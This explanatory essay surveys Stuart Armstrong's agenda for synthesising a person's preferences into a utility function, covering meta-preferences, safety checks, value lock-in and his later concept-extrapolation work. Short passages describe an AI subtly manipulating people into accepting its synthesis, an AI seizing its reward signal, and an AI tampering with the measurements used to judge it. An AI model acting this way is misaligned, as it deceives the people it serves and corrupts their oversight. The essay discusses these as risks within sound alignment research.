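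The quality of these results depends on the weights. A commenter on one of Armstrong's later posts pointed out that people find it hard to use a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not notice the difficulty. Someone might rate a tragedy as ten times as bad as a nuisance only because the numbers they normally use go no higher.

### Outcomes that no preference connects

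If a person's only preferences were A>C and B>D, minimising the energy would not determine how A and C compare with B and D, or where another outcome, E, belongs. Armstrong gives every connected group of outcomes the same average utility. A and B would each get 1/2, C and D would each get −1/2, and E would get 0. When a reader asked why, he replied that there was no information to distinguish the groups.

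This is a natural default, but the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. A commenter noticed this problem in an earlier version of the method. If someone adds a near-copy of A to the group containing A and C, A's utility has to fall from 1/2 to about 1/3 to keep the group's average at zero. B then ranks above A, even though the person has not changed their mind.

Incommensurable options cause trouble for the same reason. If Sartre's student has no preference that links joining the fight with staying with his mother, the rule gives the two groups equal averages. The slightest improvement to either option would then decide his choice, a result the student would reject.

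Armstrong ran into this in October 2019, when he tried the whole procedure on an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes) from a conveyor belt into bins. It prefers a rube in the rube bin to one on the floor, and prefers the floor to both the blegg bin and the belt. It also dislikes seeing an object move a step to the right along the belt, which eventually carries it out of the room. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation.

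The robot cares less about bleggs, and its preference for having them on the floor rather than on the belt has a weight of zero, so nothing connects a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else. Suppose each step to the right lowers utility by 1. Equal averages make the utilities along the belt 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, rather than the 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 one would expect. A blegg at the start of the belt therefore has a higher utility than one on the floor, though the robot has no such preference. Armstrong agrees that these values are odd and uses the robot's meta-preferences to remove them.

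### Preferences about preferences

Most meta-preferences support or oppose other preferences, as when someone wants to be more generous. Armstrong first combines the meta-preferences by the ordinary method. He then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern, and combines those preferences using the new weights.

The robot has a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Its weight is small compared with the utilities on the belt, yet it eliminates them completely because it acts on the weights of the two preferences that produced them, and both weights are even smaller. The same mechanism could do harm in a person, since a mild wish to ignore some kind of consideration could erase many faint preferences that together mattered a lot.

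Another of the robot's meta-preferences is to treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. This moves each pair of weights closer together by a fixed amount. For example, if the weights were 5 for rubes and 3 for bleggs, a symmetry preference with a weight of 0.5 would change them to 4.5 and 3.5. A symmetry preference with a weight of 1 or more would make them equal.

People can also have preferences about the synthesis itself. For instance, a philosopher might want simple principles to count for more. The robot's synthesis meta-preference is that uncertain preferences should count for less, so Armstrong subtracts each preference's standard deviation from its weight and calculates a second utility function. He then mixes this with the standard one, in proportions that depend on the weight of the synthesis meta-preference and on a default weight for the standard method. The designers would have to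 choose that default, which would limit how far a person can change the procedure.

Armstrong allows a synthesis meta-preference to affect the process but not to dictate the form of the result, so "Simple preferences should get extra weight" is acceptable but "U_H should be simple" is not. He also wants the synthesis to draw partly on the person's own reasoning. An AI could explain a contradiction to the person and ask for a verdict, or ask whether a factor such as race should affect their decisions at all. If the verdict stayed the same however the AI presented the evidence, it would be a strong candidate for the person's considered view. Armstrong expects people like him to agree on whether the number of lives saved should dominate medical decisions, but to give widely varying answers about population ethics. A person's reasoning would override their other preferences only if they gave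 it a lot of weight, since people do not always change their minds when they cannot find the flaw in an argument.

The meta-preferences must be ordered so that each refers only to those below it, which prevents loops. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so if it could add weight to all simple preferences, it would repeatedly strengthen itself. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself. Armstrong avoids this by always starting from the standard method, which the meta-preferences may then modify in specific ways. A higher position in the order does not give a meta-preference more power, so a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

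Armstrong leaves out preferences that refer to themselves and cannot fit into any order. He thinks that theories of uncertainty about logical facts could deal with the formal paradoxes, but he worries more that people tend to reject values because someone has imposed them. This amounts to a preference for rejecting any U_H that a synthesis produces. If an AI told a person what they really preferred, they would almost inevitably reject its answer.

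Tim Genewein suggested to Armstrong that people might accept the result more readily if they helped construct it. Armstrong also raised the possibility that an AI with a fairly safe U_H might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change their U_H when they objected, and warned that people would trust the AI even less if they discovered the manipulation. The objection is strong because Armstrong designed the earlier steps specifically to stop an AI from shaping the preferences it measures.

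Charlie Steiner distrusts the higher levels altogether. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he writes that people often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI put them into practice. He already distrusts such an AI, and each additional level makes him trust it less. He agrees that Armstrong's scheme needs the levels, but only because it collects isolated answers and has no overall model of the person to make them consistent. Armstrong's limits on what meta-preferences may do reduce the danger, but they do not help if the person sincerely holds a bad principle and gives it a high weight.

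### Preferences about oneself

Identity preferences concern the kind of person someone is. For example, Armstrong wants to understand how black holes work himself, which is different from wanting some human to understand them. He regards such preferences as more fragile than preferences about the world, and suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum. If someone's sense of who they are depends on being honest and brave, a sum treats scores of 5 and 1 as equal to scores of 3 and 3, whereas a minimum gives 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second. Under a minimum, extra bravery cannot make up for a loss of honesty. Smoothing makes the change gradual when the lower score overtakes the higher one.

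Armstrong later decided that the formula should follow from how the person makes trade-offs. To learn this, an AI would have to ask about situations in which some preferences are much more satisfied than they are now, and people's answers about these are less reliable.

In the toy model, a second robot joins the first. At the start, the first robot does not mind which of them puts an object in the right bin. Halfway through, it begins to want to have achieved at least as much as the other. While it is behind, it cares mainly about its own sorting, but once it has caught up, it no longer minds who does the sorting. One function that behaves this way is the smaller of the robot's own score and the average of the two scores. Armstrong uses a smoothed minimum to represent the pattern less rigidly.

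The robot did not foresee this change of attitude, so the synthesis has to choose between the robot's earlier and later answers. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for following its future judgements, the synthesis can use the judgements the robot will actually make instead of the ones it wrongly predicts.

### Ranking the Star Wars films

Armstrong tried a small synthesis on himself by ranking the main Star Wars films. He was sure from the beginning that *The Empire Strikes Back* was excellent and *The Phantom Menace* terrible. He could easily compare *A New Hope* with *The Force Awakens*, because he considered them essentially the same film. He found it much harder to compare *A New Hope*, which is elegant but has little depth, with *The Last Jedi*, which he thought was a mess but with some of the most beautiful scenes in the series.

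Armstrong compared films by whichever criteria came to mind, such as memorable characters or the cost of war, and then removed the circular preferences. He expected *Revenge of the Sith* to do better than it did, but it lost each direct comparison with the films outside its trilogy. Because he planned to publish the list, he favoured criteria he could defend. He really liked *The Rise of Skywalker*, but could not justify putting it above *A New Hope*, so he ranked them equal.

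Armstrong says this ordering did not exist until he synthesised it, and that he would have produced a substantially different one in another mood. He takes this as evidence that people construct such rankings and that the process has no single correct result. He expects an AI to do the job more systematically, by considering how he would answer at many different times.

The exercise also made him less sure about meta-preferences. His dislike of circular rankings seemed to be a meta-preference, but his preference for defensible criteria was partly subconscious, and his wish to do justice to *Revenge of the Sith* looked more like an ordinary preference. He wrote that if the category was unclear, that part of the agenda needed improvement. A commenter doubted that people have meta-preferences that behave systematically, and suspected that there are only statistical regularities in their moment-to-moment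 preferences.

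## Judging whether the result is safe to use

### A standard from outside the synthesis

Even a careful synthesis could extend someone's preferences badly. Armstrong imagines combining a person's wishes about autonomy, pain and personal growth into a utility function that recommends killing everyone. The agenda's first protection is that people also hold strong general preferences, such as "don't kill everyone". U_H includes these preferences, which push it away from the outcomes the person would most obviously call disasters.

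That protection depends on the quality of the synthesis, so Armstrong also wanted to judge the result by a standard outside it. He admitted that this sounds perverse, since U_H is by definition a synthesis of everything the person prefers, which seems to leave no other standard to judge it by. But he argued that some preferences do not fit into a small mental model that compares two situations. For example, someone may fear a "siren world", which would look irresistible to anyone inspecting it but be terrible to live in. A designer could rewrite this fear as an ordinary meta-preference, but would probably lose part of its meaning, especially while people only half understand it.

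Armstrong calls such standards global meta-preferences. Another example starts from the argument that inconsistent preferences do people little harm. If the argument is sound, U_H can safely follow a person's quirks more closely. A synthesis can easily include an instruction to follow quirks closely, but it provides no good way to judge whether the argument is sound.

Armstrong would use these standards sparingly. Designers could formalise a few and either check U_H themselves or have an AI check it during the synthesis. He also thinks a final judge with a veto is a sensible precaution when errors would do more harm than perfection would do good. Most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences, so designers may have to apply their own standards instead of the person's, and Armstrong asks them to notice when they do.

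He also requires the method to be robust to small changes. A different scale or default weight may lead to a very different world, but should not lead to a much worse one. This may be achievable because most people's preferences have diminishing returns and the future could be very rich, so partly satisfying a minor preference would use almost none of its resources. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he pointed out that few people know how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, yet nearly any answer they might give leads to a world with both art and living people. The argument fails for preferences that are directly opposed, such as a wish for extreme suffering and a wish to prevent it.

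Armstrong proposed testing the synthesis by running it in complicated toy environments and looking for surprises. But the tester has to recognise a disaster without a definition of one. In an earlier sketch of the theory, Armstrong noted that a full definition of a terrible outcome could itself serve as a utility function. His greatest fear was that he would keep adding patches until he could think of no more problems, while problems he had not thought of remained.

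### Whether a rough version would do

No real AI could compute U_H exactly, since it depends on millions of answers to questions nobody has asked. An AI would instead use an approximation, which Armstrong calls V_H. He expects V_H to differ greatly from U_H by most formal measures, but thinks a world chosen using V_H would still rank highly by U_H.

Armstrong argues that a very intelligent AI would not end all meaningful human contact just because relationships can be painful and people dislike pain. It would see, as anyone can, that most people would not accept total loneliness as a good outcome. He finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly recognise but a smart AI would not, though he warns that one should be careful with such arguments.

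Safety depends heavily on the AI's understanding. If V_H were always within ε of U_H, the world with the highest V_H would be at most 2ε worse than the best possible world, because the AI could overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best world by ε. But Armstrong accepts that the difference may be large. A small average error would not guarantee safety either. Suppose V_H is right about all but one of a million possible futures, but that one is terrible and V_H ranks it above the rest. An AI that maximises V_H will choose it. Armstrong cites arguments that an AI can avoid this by accounting properly for its uncertainty, and acknowledges that other researchers dispute them.

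A commenter on the agenda objected that if designers build the synthesis separately and then give the resulting function to an AI, the AI's intelligence is no evidence that the synthesis works. Armstrong replied that his argument was about the value of approximating the ideal. The commenter took this to mean that if the ideal synthesis is a good definition of human preferences, a smart AI can approximate it without making mistakes that people would recognise. That left the questions of how to tell the AI to aim for the result of the ideal synthesis, and why to believe that this result captures what people care about. Armstrong answered the first by saying that one would give the AI a grounding for its symbols, the definition of U_H, and a list of valid ways to approximate it. He pointed to the rest of the agenda to answer the second, and agreed that both questions needed more research.

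The restated argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI already aims at U_H. An AI might understand that people hate loneliness and still pursue something else. The argument also covers only failures that people would recognise, which excludes siren worlds. Another commenter added that the AI also has a symbol grounding problem. Even a perfect account of what "rich" means in a person's head has to be translated into the concepts the AI uses to model the world and choose its actions.

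### Reflection and lock-in

Many philosophers would test U_H by asking whether the person would accept it after long reflection, once they had revised their preferences and meta-preferences until these were consistent. This state is called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong does not aim for it because he thinks it would lead many different people to adopt similar, simple values and discard most of what they had cared about.

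In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong illustrated the danger of gradual changes in values with a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. He creates a more compassionate successor, which does the same. Eventually, one successor values insects as much as people. A later one values rocks as much as people and gets rid of humanity because people damage mountains. Armstrong would prevent this by requiring each successor to satisfy the original person's idea of compassion as well as its predecessor's.

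The interviewer objected that this favours whichever version of a person exists now. Armstrong replied that enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi or a saint, so he needs some criterion for choosing among his possible future selves, and he can only start from the criteria he has. He was willing to average his present preferences with those of "reasonable" future selves, if someone could define "reasonable".

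A commenter on his earlier sketch had the opposite worry: if there are objective moral truths and U_H ignores them, only a small fraction of the universe's resources might be used as the true morality requires, which would be a terrible outcome by that morality's standard. Many people also have bad meta-preferences, so a synthesis that follows them could make their mistakes permanent. The commenter wanted researchers to first understand how philosophical reasoning works, or governments to coordinate so that competition does not force anyone to settle their values early.

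Armstrong answered that he would defer to a moral theory backed by compelling reasons, but that moral realism seemed less coherent the more he worked on the subject. He was happy to add some realist assumptions, which he expected to move U_H from one adequate result to another. He would give more weight to a person's ordinary preferences if their meta-preferences were terrible. A third participant pointed out that people must eventually hand control to some procedure chosen in advance, and was not sure that Armstrong's was worse than the alternatives.

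An AI has little reason to change its own utility function. A good moral argument discovered after the AI starts work can therefore change its behaviour only if U_H already includes a wish to be persuaded by such arguments, and Armstrong restricts wishes of that kind. He has good reasons to want a stable function and to guard against persuasion, but together these aims leave little room to correct a philosophical mistake.

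### Letting the AI work out what people want

Some researchers doubted that anyone needed an explicit definition of human preferences. One commenter argued that a superintelligent AI could work out what people want, so designers only have to make it try to help people. On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes it hard to design an explicit system for learning preferences, but does not stop a generally capable AI from learning them.

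Armstrong replied that there is no fact about "what humans want" for the AI to discover. There are facts about what people say they want and what they would agree to after reflection, but choosing one as the definition requires a normative assumption. Another commenter called the indirect approach passing the buck, because it relies on the AI staying safe while it finishes the theory. The first commenter thought a good theory of agents might make it possible to point an AI at "trying to help" without first defining what people want. Both commenters thought somebody should work on a theory of preferences, but they disagreed about whether safety depended on it.

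Supporters of the indirect approach still have to say what counts as help, though the approach looks more practical because they do not have to specify all of a person's preferences. An AI could try to help a smoker by providing cigarettes or by hiding them, depending on which of the smoker's preferences it follows.

Armstrong thought that his theory could improve other methods even if nobody built U_H. These methods include asking people what they want, observing what they choose, and imagining an idealised philosopher thinking for centuries. Each has known failures, since people lie, they choose irrationally, and a philosopher's values may drift. A designer could give the AI a list of exceptions, but the AI would not know how to handle a failure missing from the list. Armstrong would also tell the AI why each exception is one. A lie is an exception because the person's words differ from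 their mental model, and an AI that knows this can look for the same difference in situations the designer never considered. The explanation is useful only if the AI can learn something about the mental model, so this principled patching still depends on the agenda's hardest step.

He also argued that some safety methods already require a small part of U_H. A low-impact AI, which is supposed to change the world as little as possible, must treat a nuclear war as a large effect and switching on an orange light as a small one. Both have physical consequences that spread across the universe, so he thinks the difference depends on what people care about. Other researchers disagreed that low impact requires learning human values. Armstrong clarified that it requires only a part of those values that nearly everyone shares.

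### Limits the agenda accepts

A synthesis of a bigoted or selfish person's preferences will be bigoted or selfish. Correcting the person's mistaken beliefs would not remove cruelty that is not based on a factual error.

Armstrong's agenda did not cover how to combine different people's utility functions, but he suggested excluding preferences for harming others. It is unclear where to draw the line between preferences that seem harmless, such as enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess, and those that don't, such as wanting to see someone dropped into acid. Anyone combining the functions would also have to decide which animals and future beings count.

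Moral growth is harder to accommodate. People with a fixed U_H could still gain skills and knowledge, and some factual discoveries would change their politics. For example, someone who wants people to flourish might become an anarchist after learning that anarchism achieves this best. But many people want their basic values to be able to change too. Armstrong considered programming a gradual shift towards less selfish values, but thought this was a cheat because the final values would be known from the start. Allowing real change within limits would make an AI less efficient, so something would have to stop the AI from optimising that freedom away.

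This was one of his two greatest conceptual worries, along with people's tendency to reject any U_H they are given. He joked that "the best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used". His suggestion that an AI might subtly steer people towards a fairly safe U_H would also weaken the checks described above. The AI would have influenced the people best placed to notice a mistake, so their acceptance of U_H would be poor evidence that it is any good.

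### When concepts break down

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") meets objects that are neither. The first is a purple cube. The robot could ignore it, treat it as a rube with a smaller reward, or use separate bins for objects in between. All three rules fit its existing preferences. A purple icosahedron is harder to classify because its colour is halfway between red and blue and its shape is between a cube and a ball. This robot treats it as closer to a rube because it pays attention to sharp edges, but another robot might classify it differently.

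The robot then encounters objects that float, glow or change shape, and it is given a button that stops them from arriving. If its utility depends only on definite rubes and bleggs, the button is worthless, since the robot can ignore everything else. But if its utility function gives partial credit for resemblance and penalises letting objects leave on the belt, the robot could lose utility by ignoring a strange object or by putting it in the wrong bin. A cautious robot, which counts possible losses more heavily than possible gains, would then press the button.

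Armstrong advises attaching a small penalty to futures in which human moral categories stop working, because he thinks large losses are more likely there than large gains. He does not object to a radically different future as long as those categories still work. They can also become hard to apply in familiar life. For example, when an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, people may be unsure whether to resist the leader as a tyrant or wait for the next election.

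Armstrong's later work has concentrated on handling unfamiliar situations, since nobody can avoid them all. He calls the breakdown of concepts in those situations "model splintering" and the repair "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with the definition of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which always accompanied permanent unconsciousness and decay. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Extrapolating the concept means keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they moved to brain death. In his slides *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong describes many AI safety problems in these terms. For example, an AI that seizes control of its reward signal has broken the link between the signal and the behaviour its designers wanted.

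Armstrong told the AXRP podcast that no theory guarantees that human values can be extended safely, and none rules it out. The path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women is a hopeful example. The 2019 agenda gives some guidance on how to extend values. A person's past behaviour doesn't rule out that they will reverse their values when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, but if asked, they would say they didn't want such a reversal, and this meta-preference counts against it.

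By 2023, Armstrong had co-founded a company, Aligned AI, with Rebecca Gorman. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) on a video game. An agent learned to play on 100,000 levels that always had a coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

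The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to going right and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. Without that choice, a "prudent" agent pursued the average of both goals.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
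| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the company considered this an important breakthrough. The prudent agent's improvement is the more relevant one for U_H, because nobody told the agent which goal was right. But the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and a game with two obvious candidate goals is far simpler than a person's values.

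In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues describe how the method classifies images and text. They train several classifiers on labelled examples in which two concepts always occur together, such as an animal and its usual background. They then add unlabelled examples in which the concepts sometimes occur separately. With two classifiers, ACE finds the examples on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. If the first gives an image a 40% chance of showing a husky and the second gives it 70%, the chance that the first answers "no" and the second "yes" is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. ACE ranks the images by this probability, then makes a second ranking by the probability of the opposite disagreement. If the designers assume that the concepts differ in at least 10% of 1,000 images, ACE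 uses the top 50 from each ranking.

The 10% setting, which assumes the concepts differ in 10% of cases, beat every rival method across six datasets when that assumption was correct, but its advantage shrank as the concepts differed more often. A 50% setting was best when they differed in at least half of cases and did poorly when they differed in fewer. Daniels and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the true percentage without labels. In an early test on language models, ACE performed competitively at detecting when an AI had tampered with the measurements used to judge it.

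Concept extrapolation produces several possible meanings of a concept, and someone still has to choose among them, usually with a few extra labels. Armstrong sees asking a person to choose as a stopgap for today's systems. He considers finding the right candidate most of the difficulty, and hopes that an AI will eventually make the choice using idealised feedback or a cautious mixture of the candidates. That choice is also a normative assumption, so concept extrapolation reduces the problem but does not remove it.

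Charlie Steiner, who had criticised the 2019 agenda, published a related plan in 2022, *New year, new research agenda post*. He shares much of Armstrong's philosophy but is more interested in how an AI would learn. In his plan, the AI would generate a huge number of models that predict people's behaviour partly by assigning them values, then score the models using human labels and some starting rules. One model might predict a smoker's behaviour well by assigning him a desire for cigarettes. If the smoker would rather be seen as addicted, the AI would adjust its scoring rules slightly in that direction and repeat the process. Steiner had distrusted the higher levels of preference in Armstrong's agenda, and his plan lets them change the method only a little at a time.

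Steiner wrote that researchers could not yet design a satisfactory system of this kind even with unlimited computing power. He also warned that explicit theories of value make it easier for researchers to fool themselves, because such theories depend on long chains of reasoning. People who believe they have solved the problem may also give up control of an AI sooner.
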